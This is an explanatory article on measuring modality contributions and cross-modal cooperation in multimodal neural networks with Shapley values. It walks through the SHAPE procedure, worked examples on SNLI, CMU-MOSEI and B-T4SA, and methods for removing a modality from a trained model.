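# Measuring modality contributions and cross-modal cooperation in multimodal networks with Shapley values

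## Multimodal networks and the Shapley value

A multimodal network is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and its caption, or several types of scan of the same patient. Developers usually judge such a network by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly, but accuracy does not show which inputs mattered. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. It can be used to split the network's accuracy into one share per kind of input.

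Suppose a network uses the transcript and video frames of a filmed product review to judge whether the review is favourable, and gets 90% of test reviews right. An engineer then pairs each transcript with the frames of a randomly chosen other review, and the accuracy stays at 90%. Measured by accuracy, the network relies only on the transcript. A second network with the same 90% accuracy might depend heavily on both inputs, but accuracy on the original reviews would not distinguish the two networks.

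The frames may have made no difference for either of two reasons, and the swap cannot distinguish them. They may hold nothing about the reviewer's opinion beyond what the transcript gives, in which case the network loses nothing by ignoring them. Or they may hold evidence that the transcript lacks, which the network has not learned to use. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, chose three datasets that differ in this respect. In B-T4SA, a collection of tweets with images, the text mostly agrees with the sentiment label, while many images seem irrelevant to it. CMU-MOSEI consists of videos of people speaking, with transcripts made from the audio, so the two inputs overlap heavily, and a model trained on text alone comes very close to the best multimodal ones. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which depends on the relation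 between the two. Even when the inputs complement each other, the network may not learn to use one of them well. Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapKO*, call this modality dominance. The network relies too much on the most predictive input and undertrains the weaker ones, which becomes a problem when a hospital cannot supply the dominant scan.

### Modalities and fusion

A modality is one kind of input to a model. The survey *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the word for any way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon, from raw sensor data such as a speech recording to abstractions such as the words extracted from it. In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) define modalities relative to the task, so that two inputs belong to different modalities if the learning system receives them in different representations, or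 if no one-to-one mapping connects their basic units of information. They prefer this to a definition based on human senses, which puts images and written text together because people see both, or one based on encoding, which separates a PNG from a JPEG of the same picture.

Papers that report modality scores often use the term "modality" loosely. Hu and colleagues treat the two sentences of an SNLI pair as two modalities, although both are English text, and Nizam and colleagues treat three types of MRI scan as three modalities. Shapley values can be computed for any division of the input into blocks, but the division affects the scores, so it is worth checking.

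Fusion refers to where and how a network combines its modalities. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) distinguishes three main types. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed inputs before they enter the main model. Intermediate fusion uses a separate encoder to learn a representation of each modality, then combines the representations in later layers. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality, then combines the predictions by voting, averaging or a small trained classifier. Intermediate fusion, also called joint fusion, is the most common type according to *MILES* (2025). Late fusion lets a developer use a different pretrained model for each input, but Hu and colleagues note that it makes interactions between low-level features hard to learn.

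The labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" are applied inconsistently to vision-language models. Many of these models consist of a pretrained image encoder attached to a pretrained language model. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, call that design late fusion and reserve "early" for models trained on all modalities from the start. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) classifies BLIP-2, a well-known model of this kind, as early fusion because the image features join the text before the language model processes either. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking both the architecture and the training schedule. The timing of fusion can also shift the balance between modalities. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), early fusion preserved performance on text, while late fusion favoured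 vision by a margin that shrank as the models grew.

### The cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function V, which assigns a number V(S) to every coalition S, meaning any subset of the players, including the empty set and N itself. In a multimodal network, the players are the modalities. A coalition is the set of modalities left intact when the analyst removes the rest, and V(S) is typically the network's accuracy with that set. Nizam and colleagues also allow other performance measures, such as the AUC (a ranking measure that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking) or the loss with its sign reversed so that higher is better. V(∅), the value with no modalities, must be set by convention. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same game to teams of language models, sets it to a floor such as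 zero or chance performance.

The way an analyst obtains V(S) determines what the scores describe. If the analyst removes inputs from a single trained network, the scores describe that network. Training a new predictor for each subset of modalities instead produces scores that describe the data and the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach and defines V(S) as the reduction in prediction error relative to a baseline that uses no modality. With the best possible predictors and the standard classification loss, the expected value of V(S) equals the mutual information between the modalities in S and the label, and adding a modality never lowers it. In a fixed network, by contrast, restoring a modality can lower accuracy.

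The marginal contribution of modality i to a coalition S is V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), the gain from adding i to the modalities already in S. This gain depends on which modalities S contains. In the conventionally trained prostate-cancer network that Nizam and colleagues used as a baseline, T2-weighted MRI scans alone gave an AUC of 0.656, well above chance, but adding them to the other two scan types left the AUC unchanged at 0.831. Neither figure alone fairly measures the T2-weighted scan's contribution.

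The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 that Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, counts among the central concepts of cooperative game theory. Let the players arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the Shapley value of modality i is

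φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ),

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of modalities in S. The fraction is a share of orderings. There are n! orders in which n modalities can arrive. For i to find exactly the members of S already present, those members must come first, in any of |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 modalities must come afterwards, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three modalities the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for each of the two ways of arriving second, and 1/3 for arriving last.

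To see the rule at work, give the review classifier a third input, the soundtrack, and suppose that favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, so that guessing yields 50%. Invented accuracies for the eight coalitions might be:

| Modalities left intact | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| transcript | 80 |
| soundtrack | 68 |
| frames | 50 |
| transcript, soundtrack | 86 |
| transcript, frames | 80 |
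| soundtrack, frames | 74 |
| all three | 92 |

Three modalities can arrive in six orders. Each row below gives the percentage points that each modality adds on arrival.

| Order of arrival | Transcript | Soundtrack | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcript, soundtrack, frames | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| transcript, frames, soundtrack | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| soundtrack, transcript, frames | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| soundtrack, frames, transcript | 18 | 18 | 6 |
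| frames, transcript, soundtrack | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| frames, soundtrack, transcript | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 24 | 15 | 3 |

The frames add nothing alone or when only the transcript is present, but they add 6 points whenever the soundtrack is already present. The soundtrack comes before the frames in half of the orders, so the frames get a score of 3. The three modalities' scores sum to 42, the difference in points between guessing and the full network's 92%. Two simpler measures don't sum to 42. The gains from using each modality alone sum to 48 (30, 18 and 0), and the losses from removing each one from the full set sum to 36 (18, 12 and 6).

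### The four axioms

Many rules could divide 42 points among three modalities. The case for Shapley's is that it alone satisfies four conditions.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to V(N) − V(∅). For modalities, the scores therefore divide the accuracy above the no-input baseline. If a network reaches 92% on a task where guessing yields 50%, the scores add up to 42 percentage points. Changing the baseline changes this total, so a paper has to state how it set V(∅).

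Symmetry requires that two players receive equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition of the other players. Shapley's example from 1967 is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove sell together for a dollar and unpaired gloves are worthless. If three players own one glove each, two right and one left, the owners of the right gloves each receive about 17 cents and the owner of the left glove about 67. The same split applies to two interchangeable microphones and a camera in a task that needs both sound and picture, so the camera's share of the gain is two thirds. If the analyst merges the microphones into a single "audio" modality, the camera's share falls to one half, although the network has not changed.

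The null player axiom gives zero to any player who never changes the value of any coalition, so a modality that the network ignores scores zero. A zero score does not prove that the network ignores a modality, because one that adds 4 points in some orders and subtracts 4 in equally many others also averages to zero. Hu and colleagues state a different version, the dummy axiom, in which a player who adds V({i}) to every coalition receives V({i}). For the empty coalition, this holds only if V(∅) is zero. With raw accuracy, V(∅) is the guessing rate, which is 50% for the review classifier, so the null player version is the right one here.

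Additivity means that if a game's value function is the sum of two others, each player's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in those two games. Accuracy is an average over test examples, so a modality's score on a dataset is the average of its scores on the individual examples. An analyst can break this score down by class or patient group and recover the total as a weighted average. A score based on the AUC can't be broken down this way because the AUC compares pairs of examples.

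The review classifier also shows why the four axioms allow only one set of shares. Its accuracies break down into a base of 50 points, 30 that appear whenever the transcript is present, 18 that appear whenever the soundtrack is, a loss of 12 when both are present because they partly repeat each other, and 6 that appear only when the soundtrack and the frames are present together. If the last piece is treated as its own game, the transcript is a null player and gets nothing, while the soundtrack and the frames are symmetric and, by efficiency, get 3 points each. The same reasoning splits the loss of 12 into two losses of 6. By additivity, the transcript then gets 30 − 6 = 24 points, the soundtrack 18 − 6 + 3 = 15 and the frames 3. Every game has exactly one such breakdown, so any rule that obeys the axioms must give the same shares. (Interaction indices, which score pairs of modalities, build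 on these joint terms.) *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need only hold for games built from the given game and its subgames, which suits an analyst who is studying a single network rather than all possible games.

The Shapley value is unique only once the value function is fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states this condition explicitly for the version of the theorem that machine-learning papers usually cite, and treats the choice of value function as important in its own right. If two analysts study the same network, but one replaces the missing frames with a black screen and the other uses frames from another video, they can get different scores that both satisfy every axiom.

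### From features to modalities

Machine-learning researchers first applied the Shapley value to single features, such as a column in a table or a patch of an image. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP explains one prediction at a time. The players are the features of that input, and the value of a coalition is the model's expected output when only the features in the coalition are known. Lundberg and Lee credit three earlier methods with the same basic idea, though these differed in how they withheld a feature. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every subset of features, whereas Shapley sampling values keep one model and average over substitutes drawn from the training data. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value is the only consistent choice within a family of explanation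 methods, and they found faster ways to approximate it.

SHAP needs approximations because the number of coalitions doubles with every added player, and an image has thousands of features. When the players are whole modalities, there are few enough coalitions to evaluate them all: two modalities form four coalitions, and four form sixteen. Nizam and colleagues evaluate every coalition repeatedly while training a single network. Hu and colleagues moved from features to modalities with their SHAPE scores, which use accuracy on the test set as the value function.

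## Computing contribution and cooperation from accuracy with two modalities

The SHAPE procedure, which Hu and colleagues presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2022, uses a trained network and a labelled test set to compute a contribution score for each modality and a cooperation score for the pair. With two modalities, four accuracies determine these scores exactly. Three of the accuracies require one run each over the test set, and the fourth requires only a count of the labels.

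### The procedure

For modalities 1 and 2, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the intact test set and record its accuracy, V(both).
2. Replace modality 2 with zeros in every test example, run the network again and record V(1). Then restore modality 2, replace modality 1 with zeros and record V(2).
3. Find the most common class and record the accuracy of always giving that answer. This is V(neither).
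4. Compute the contribution scores φ(1) and φ(2) and the cooperation score C from the formulas below.
5. Divide all three scores by V(both).

φ(1) = ½ [V(1) − V(neither)] + ½ [V(both) − V(2)]

φ(2) = ½ [V(2) − V(neither)] + ½ [V(both) − V(1)]

C = V(both) − V(1) − V(2) + V(neither)

The first two formulas are the Shapley value for two players, who can arrive in only two orders. C starts from the joint gain, V(both) − V(neither), and subtracts the gain that each modality brings alone. It also equals the amount by which modality 1 adds more when modality 2 is present than when it is absent, and the same is true with the modalities exchanged. Substituting C into the first formula gives a shorter one:

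φ(1) = [V(1) − V(neither)] + ½ C

A modality's contribution is thus the accuracy gain from using it alone plus half of the cooperation. This helps readers interpret published scores, because a large contribution can come from either part.

In step 3, Hu and colleagues use the majority class instead of setting both inputs to zeros. With zeros, the network would receive the same input for every test example and so give the same answer each time. They argue that this answer depends on accidents of training, such as the initial weights. On a dataset with balanced classes the choice makes no difference, since every fixed answer is right equally often. In the CMU-MOSEI test data, however, 71.04% of the labels are positive. If two blank inputs made a network answer "negative", V(neither) would be at most 28.96%. Each contribution would then rise by at least 21 percentage points and C would fall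 by at least 42, with no change in how the network treats real inputs.

The calculation of V(1) and V(2) still replaces the missing modality with zeros, although a blank input may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline values needs more thought.

### Why the contributions need a companion score

This example uses three tasks, each with two equally common labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each task has a network that makes the best possible use of whatever input remains.

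In the first task, each modality carries one binary digit, and the label is the XOR of the two digits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). Neither digit alone helps predict the label, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ. In the second task, the modalities are identical copies, and either one determines the label. In the third, modality 1 determines the label and modality 2 is noise. The table gives accuracies in per cent and scores in percentage points, before any division by accuracy.

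| Task | V(neither) | V(1) | V(2) | V(both) | φ(1) | φ(2) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 | +50 |
| Duplicated modality | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| One useful modality | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The XOR and duplicate networks have the same accuracy and the same contributions, so only C distinguishes them. A broken sensor on either input would reduce the XOR network to guessing but leave the duplicate network's accuracy unchanged. In the shorter formula, each XOR modality adds nothing alone and receives half of +50, while each duplicate adds 50 points alone and loses half of the overlap.

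A C near zero is harder to interpret because C, like the contributions, is an average over test examples, so positive and negative cases can cancel. Suppose half of a test set is XOR examples and half is duplicated ones. A network that has learned both perfectly has an accuracy of 50 with neither modality, 75 with either one alone, and 100 with both. Its contributions are 25 and 25, and its C is zero. An analyst who suspects such a mixture can compute C separately for each class or type of example.

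C also describes how a network uses its inputs, which may not reflect what they contain. A network trained on the duplicated modalities could learn to use only the first copy. Its accuracies would then be 50, 100, 50 and 100, and its scores would match the third row of the table. A clearly negative C is evidence that the network can use either of two overlapping inputs, but a C of zero does not rule out overlap.

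### A worked example: early fusion on SNLI

Each SNLI pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, which may or may not follow from the premise. Hu and colleagues report that their early-fusion network has an accuracy of 82.47% on this dataset, with contributions of 21.34 for the premise and 38.25 for the hypothesis, and a cooperation score of 42.52. They do not report the other three coalition accuracies, but these can be reconstructed.

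The contributions add up to 59.59% of the full accuracy, or 49.14 points. By the efficiency axiom, this sum is the gain over V(neither), so V(neither) is 82.47 − 49.14 = 33.33%, the rate for guessing among three equally common labels. The shorter formula then gives the two single-modality accuracies. As fractions of the full accuracy, the premise's contribution minus half of C is 0.2134 − 0.2126 = 0.0008, so accuracy with the premise alone is about 0.06 points above guessing. For the hypothesis, the difference is 0.3825 − 0.2126 = 0.1699, or about 14.01 points.

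| Input left intact | Reconstructed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| neither | 33.33 |
| premise only | 33.39 |
| hypothesis only | 47.34 |
| both | 82.47 (published) |

Running the procedure forwards on these four numbers confirms the reconstruction:

φ(premise) = ½ (33.39 − 33.33) + ½ (82.47 − 47.34) = 0.03 + 17.565 = 17.595

φ(hypothesis) = ½ (47.34 − 33.33) + ½ (82.47 − 33.39) = 7.005 + 24.54 = 31.545

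C = 82.47 − 33.39 − 47.34 + 33.33 = 35.07

Dividing each result by 82.47 and multiplying by 100 returns 21.34, 38.25 and 42.52, the three published scores.

Hu and colleagues include the division by accuracy in their formula for contributions but omit it from their formula for C, although their published C values appear to have been divided too. If the published 42.52 were already in percentage points, the premise-only accuracy would be 29.67%, well below chance. That could happen if blank hypotheses pushed the network toward wrong answers, but the other datasets also suggest that C was divided by accuracy. When the weaker modality alone leaves a network at its baseline, C is exactly twice that modality's contribution, provided both are on the same scale. With dense fusion on CMU-MOSEI, the published contribution of audio is 0.19 and the published C is 0.38. If only the contribution had been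 divided, C would be about 0.30. Anyone comparing a new cooperation score with the SHAPE tables should therefore divide it by accuracy first.

Almost all of the premise's score is its half of the cooperation, since the premise alone is worth only 0.06 points. It is worth so little because, to make SNLI, crowdworkers received a premise taken from an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). Every premise therefore appears with all three labels and alone gives almost no clue to the right one.

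The workers' habits of wording, however, left clues in the hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone and reached 69.00% on the test set. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports 67.0% for a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Hu and colleagues got 66.32% with their own unimodal model, but their early-fusion network reaches only 47.34% when the premise is blank. The network may have learned to compare the sentences instead of relying on the clues, or the blank premise may disrupt it, and the four accuracies are not enough to tell which.

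Poliak and colleagues report a majority-class rate of 34.28% on the SNLI test set, but the SHAPE scores imply exactly one third. Using 34.28% would lower each contribution by about half a point and raise C by about one point, too little to affect any conclusion here.

### Dividing by accuracy

Hu and colleagues took the division by accuracy from Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021). Their paper, *Perceptual Score*, scores a modality by the accuracy a network loses when that modality is shuffled among test examples. Suppose that shuffling brings two classifiers of different accuracy down to the majority-class rate. Before the division, the more accurate one gets the higher score because it loses more points, although neither beats that rate without the modality. Gat and colleagues divide by accuracy so that the score reflects only how much a model relies on the modality.

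The division narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 70% both fall to 50%, they lose 40 and 20 points, and their scores after division are 44 and 29. The stronger classifier still scores higher because both denominators include the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

For the same reason, the published SHAPE contributions add up to the share of accuracy above the baseline rather than to 100. That share is 60% for early fusion on SNLI. For a perfect network on a balanced two-class task, the contributions would add up to only 50. Dividing by accuracy doesn't change the ranking of modalities within one network or the ratio between their scores, but it can badly distort comparisons across datasets.

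With early fusion, for example, text accounts for practically the whole gain over the baseline on both B-T4SA, the collection of tweets with images, and CMU-MOSEI. Yet its published contribution is 64.40 on B-T4SA and 11.46 on CMU-MOSEI, a more than fivefold difference. The baseline is 33.33% on B-T4SA and 71.04% on CMU-MOSEI, so the CMU-MOSEI network has far less gain to divide among the modalities.

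For comparisons between tasks, Gat and colleagues offer a second denominator, 100% minus the majority-class rate, which is the largest gain a network could make. Text delivers about 92% of this possible gain on B-T4SA and 32% on CMU-MOSEI. Dividing instead by the gain the network actually made, V(both) − V(neither), gives text about 99% and 100%. This last version measures each modality's share of the actual gain, but it becomes unstable when that gain is small and is undefined when the network does no better than the baseline.

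| Denominator | Text on B-T4SA | Text on CMU-MOSEI | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full accuracy (SHAPE) | 64 | 11 | share of all correct answers |
| 100% minus majority-class rate | 92 | 32 | share of the possible gain |
| Full accuracy minus baseline | 99 | 100 | share of the gain achieved |

Gat and colleagues recommend analysing a model with both of their normalisations. If a paper reports undivided scores with the full and null accuracies, readers can divide the scores by whichever denominator they prefer. *Merit* (2026) does this for networks that decode attention from EEG recordings of brain activity and four other inputs. One of its networks has a full accuracy of 71.54% and a null accuracy of 26.00%. The five contributions are 10.39, 2.96, 0.87, 1.78 and 29.54 percentage points. Readers can check that they add up to 45.54, the difference between the two accuracies.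 Computing C also requires the accuracies of the smaller coalitions.

### The 2022 experiments

Hu and colleagues computed the scores for four ways of fusing two modalities on each of three datasets. All the networks used four-layer transformer encoders with eight attention heads and a hidden dimension of 1,024. The inputs were text as GloVe vectors (a fixed set of pretrained word representations), audio as MFCCs (a standard summary of the sound spectrum), and images as sequences of patches.

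Hu and colleagues describe the four designs in an appendix:

- Early fusion joins the embedded inputs into one sequence and feeds it to a single transformer.
- Late fusion runs a separate transformer on each modality and combines their final vectors.
- Dense fusion also keeps two pathways, but at every layer it adds a joint representation, computed by attention over both inputs, to each of them.
- Dynamic dense fusion adds learned weights that control how much of the joint representation enters each pathway.

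These were small networks even for 2022. Their best accuracy on SNLI was 85.02%, while Poliak and colleagues had listed 89.3% as the state of the art four years earlier. The results show how the scores behave on such networks but provide little evidence about large pretrained models.

The table below gives the published scores as percentages of each network's accuracy. The first and second modalities are images and text for B-T4SA, audio and text for CMU-MOSEI, and the premise and hypothesis for SNLI.

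| Dataset | Fusion | Accuracy (%) | First modality | Second modality | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-T4SA | early | 95.01 | 0.52 | 64.40 | 1.04 |
| B-T4SA | late | 95.22 | 0.00 | 65.00 | 0.00 |
| B-T4SA | dense | 94.97 | 0.24 | 64.66 | 0.48 |
| B-T4SA | dynamic dense | 95.36 | 0.01 | 65.04 | 0.01 |
| CMU-MOSEI | early | 80.22 | −0.01 | 11.46 | −0.02 |
| CMU-MOSEI | late | 80.67 | 0.04 | 11.89 | 0.09 |
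| CMU-MOSEI | dense | 79.04 | 0.19 | 9.93 | 0.38 |
| CMU-MOSEI | dynamic dense | 80.05 | −0.21 | 11.47 | −0.42 |
| SNLI | early | 82.47 | 21.34 | 38.25 | 42.52 |
| SNLI | late | 69.77 | 6.41 | 45.82 | 10.55 |
| SNLI | dense | 84.91 | 25.49 | 35.26 | 50.95 |
| SNLI | dynamic dense | 85.02 | 25.61 | 35.19 | 52.06 |

#### B-T4SA: labels made from the text

On B-T4SA, all four networks rely almost entirely on text. A text-only model reaches 94.89% accuracy, about the same as any of the multimodal networks. An image-only model reaches 41.95%, compared with 33.33% for guessing, so the images carry some information about the label, but they add little to what the text already provides.

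The dataset largely guarantees this result. Vadicamo, Carrara and colleagues built it in *Cross-Media Learning for Image Sentiment Analysis in the Wild* to train image classifiers without human labelling. They ran a text classifier on about 3.4 million tweets, kept those whose sentiment it predicted with high confidence, and gave each image the label predicted from its tweet's text. The final set has 156,862 images for each of the three labels. A network trained on B-T4SA therefore learns to reproduce a text classifier's output on texts selected because that classifier labelled them with high confidence. A low score for images on such data does not show whether images would help to predict what people felt.

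Hu and colleagues note that cooperation is higher for early and dense fusion than for the other two designs, and suggest that these designs promote mixing between the modalities. The evidence for this is thin, because dynamic dense fusion also mixes the modalities at every layer and its cooperation score is 0.01. Its learned weights may have reduced the mixing, but Hu and colleagues do not report their values. The largest score, 1.04, corresponds to about one percentage point of accuracy. The test set holds roughly 47,000 images, a tenth of the data, so a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test examples alone. It could still come from random variation in a single training run. The SHAPE contribution and cooperation scores have no error bars, and Chandy and colleagues warn that small differences between modality Shapley values, which researchers usually report as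 point estimates, may not be statistically meaningful.

#### CMU-MOSEI: a high baseline

On CMU-MOSEI, the networks are about 80% accurate, yet the contributions add up to no more than 12. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the unbalanced labels. Always answering "positive" yields 71.04% accuracy, so only 8 to 10 points remain for the two modalities to share. The researchers also suggest that the networks may be exploiting the imbalance as a shortcut and barely combining the inputs.

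The low total cannot support that suggestion, because any network that scores 80.22% over a baseline of 71.04% will have contributions adding up to about 11.4, however it works inside. The relevant evidence is how that total is divided, with practically nothing going to audio and cooperation close to zero. The modalities overlap because the transcripts come from the audio, but this does not make C negative when the network ignores one of them, as with the network that reads only one of two copies.

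It is also unclear whether the networks could have gained much from the audio. The audio-only model scored 71.04%, exactly the majority-class rate, so this architecture learned nothing useful from these audio features even without text. *A Transformer-based joint-encoding for Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2020) reports similar results for a different transformer, with two-class sentiment accuracy of 81.9% from text alone, 82.4% with audio added, and 81.5% with both audio and video. Tone of voice surely carries some sentiment that a transcript lacks, but neither study shows a small transformer extracting much of it.

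The negative scores for dynamic dense fusion mean that audio slightly reduced accuracy. The reconstructed coalition accuracies are 80.39% with text alone and 80.05% with both inputs, a difference of about three test sentences in a thousand. Because there are no error bars, it is safest to treat all the audio and cooperation scores on this dataset as zero.

Hu and colleagues note that other measures can replace accuracy, such as the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An analyst who makes this change must also recompute the baseline. Always answering "positive" on this data gives an F1 of 0.83 for the positive class, so using that score would leave even less room above the baseline than accuracy does.

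#### SNLI: where cooperation is high

SNLI is the only one of the three datasets on which the networks combine their inputs extensively. Cooperation is at least 42.52 for every design except late fusion, where it is 10.55. Late fusion also has by far the lowest accuracy, only a few points above the unimodal hypothesis model's 66.32%. Hu and colleagues conclude that tasks like this call for earlier fusion, since late fusion combines the sentences only at the last step.

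That conclusion depends on the last step of the late-fusion network, where a single linear layer turns the combined final vectors into class scores. Each class score is then the sum of one term from the premise and one from the hypothesis, so a network of this form cannot compute XOR. It can still have a cooperation score above zero, because accuracy depends on which class score is largest, and two terms that are each too weak to change the answer alone may change it together.

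Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, also encoded the two sentences separately. Their classifier had a hidden layer and took as input both sentence vectors, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference. Their best network reached 84.5% accuracy on the SNLI test set, more than Hu and colleagues' early fusion network and almost as much as Hu and colleagues' dense fusion network. By the usual definitions the design is intermediate fusion, but neither encoder receives information about the other sentence. Evidently, a network can encode the sentences separately and still do well on SNLI, as long as later layers can compare them.

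The reconstructed accuracies show where the differences in cooperation come from.

| Fusion on SNLI | Neither (%) | Premise only (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Both (%) | C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 33.3 | 34.1 | 61.6 | 69.8 | 7.4 |
| early | 33.3 | 33.4 | 47.3 | 82.5 | 35.1 |
| dense | 33.3 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 84.9 | 43.3 |
| dynamic dense | 33.3 | 33.0 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 44.3 |

From late to early fusion, C rises by about 28 points, but accuracy with both sentences rises by only 13. Most of the remaining increase comes from a 14-point fall in hypothesis-only accuracy. The same happens between early and dense fusion, where C rises by 8 points and accuracy with both sentences by little more than 2. A network's cooperation score can therefore increase because the network does better with both inputs or worse with only one.

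Hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI may fall because the network relies less on the crowdworkers' wording and more on the relation between the sentences, which would be a good sign. But the fall could equally reflect how each design handles an all-zero premise. If the early-fusion network matched the unimodal model's 66.32% on the hypothesis alone, its C would be 16 points instead of 35, with no change in its accuracy on intact pairs.

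## How to remove a modality from a trained model

A trained network needs a value for every input, so an analyst measuring the accuracy of an incomplete coalition must replace the missing modality with something else. The replacement affects every V(S) except the one for the full set. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues the removal methods behind 26 explanation techniques. It sets a minimal requirement that an input's original value must not influence the result once the input is outside the coalition, which some published methods do not meet.

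### The options

Filling the missing input with zeros takes the least compute, at one run per coalition. Hu and colleagues did this whenever a single modality was absent. It shows what the network does when that channel goes blank, which is the right test if a failed camera in the deployed system sends zeros. Otherwise, the network can mistake the zeros for real content. For example, an all-zero image is a black picture, which a network might treat as a night scene.

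Replacing the input with the dataset mean also takes one run per coalition. It measures how much the network's output changes when it receives the actual input instead of an average one, and it avoids extreme values. But the average of many photographs is a grey blur that resembles none of them, and the average of a yes/no field is a fraction, a value that no patient has.

Shuffling replaces a modality's input with the same modality from another test example. Gat and colleagues prefer it because it has no settings to tune, so two analysts can't get different scores by choosing different fill-in values. They draw five replacements per example, average the accuracy, and repeat the whole computation five times to get a standard deviation. The result shows how much accuracy depends on the modality coming from the same example as the rest of the input. Each replacement is realistic by itself,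 but the combination may not be, and a mismatched input can mislead the network, whereas a blank one only removes information. For example, pairing a furious voice with the transcript of an enthusiastic review gives the network evidence for the wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues therefore split the shuffling score in two. One version uses replacements only from examples with the same label, and the other uses replacements only from examples with a different label. They argue that the two kinds of replacement change the score in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel out in the ordinary version.

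Shuffling also changes the baseline. Suppose a network on CMU-MOSEI predicts "positive" for 71.04% of sentences, the same rate as in the labels. With both modalities shuffled, its predictions are unrelated to the labels, and its accuracy is about 59% (0.7104² + 0.2896²), 12 points below the majority-class rate. For the early-fusion network, the two contributions would have to add up to about 21 points, compared with 9 under the SHAPE convention.

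Some networks have a mask token, a special symbol or learned vector that stands for a missing input. Replacing a modality with mask tokens takes one run per coalition and shows what the network predicts when it receives an explicit signal that the modality is absent. This works only if the network was trained to treat the tokens as that signal. If the token replaced only single words during training, the network may not treat a fully masked sentence as missing text.

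Corrupting a modality, such as by blurring an image or adding noise, is a weaker intervention. It shows how much the network depends on fine detail, but requires one run for each coalition and level of corruption. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so it does not meet their requirement for removal. The accuracy measured "without" the image still depends partly on the image, which makes the image's contribution look too small.

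An analyst can instead generate a replacement for the removed modality from those that remain, for example by predicting the audio from the transcript. This estimates what the network would usually output given the known inputs. It requires a generative model that can handle every pattern of missing modalities, and any errors in that model affect the scores. A generator that fills small gaps well may do badly with a whole modality. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested a diffusion model on heart recordings from the PTB-XL dataset, treating each electrode lead as a modality. The generated data improved the classifiers' AUC when segments of a signal were missing but lowered it when whole leads were missing.

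Finally, the analyst can train a separate network on each non-empty subset of modalities. This avoids artificial inputs but requires 2ⁿ − 1 networks for n modalities, or 15 for four. Ideally, each network is trained several times, because random differences between training runs also affect the scores. The resulting scores describe the data rather than any one network.

### When a missing input breaks the network

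A network trained only on examples that contain every modality has not learned to handle a missing one, so removing one may lower its accuracy by more than the lost information would explain. Suppose that blanking modality 2 disrupts the network and lowers V(1) by an extra d points. The two-modality formulas treat this extra drop as cooperation and as part of modality 2's contribution, so the cooperation score C rises by d, the contribution of modality 2 rises by d/2, and the contribution of modality 1 falls by d/2.

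Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, looked for this kind of damage in 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. They trained models on text and images, tested them with and without the image, and compared them with models trained on text alone. In 26 of the 27 settings, the multimodal model with both inputs did best, the text-only model came second, and the multimodal model without its image came last. The last two both received only text at test time, so missing information cannot explain the difference between them.

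Removing the image lowered the multimodal models' F1 scores by 4.74 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. The largest loss came from a cross-attention network, in which each modality's layers draw directly on the other's, on a version of SNLI that uses an image as the premise. Sui and colleagues generally found larger losses in architectures with more explicit interaction between modalities. The high cooperation scores of early and dense fusion on SNLI may partly reflect the same sensitivity to missing input.

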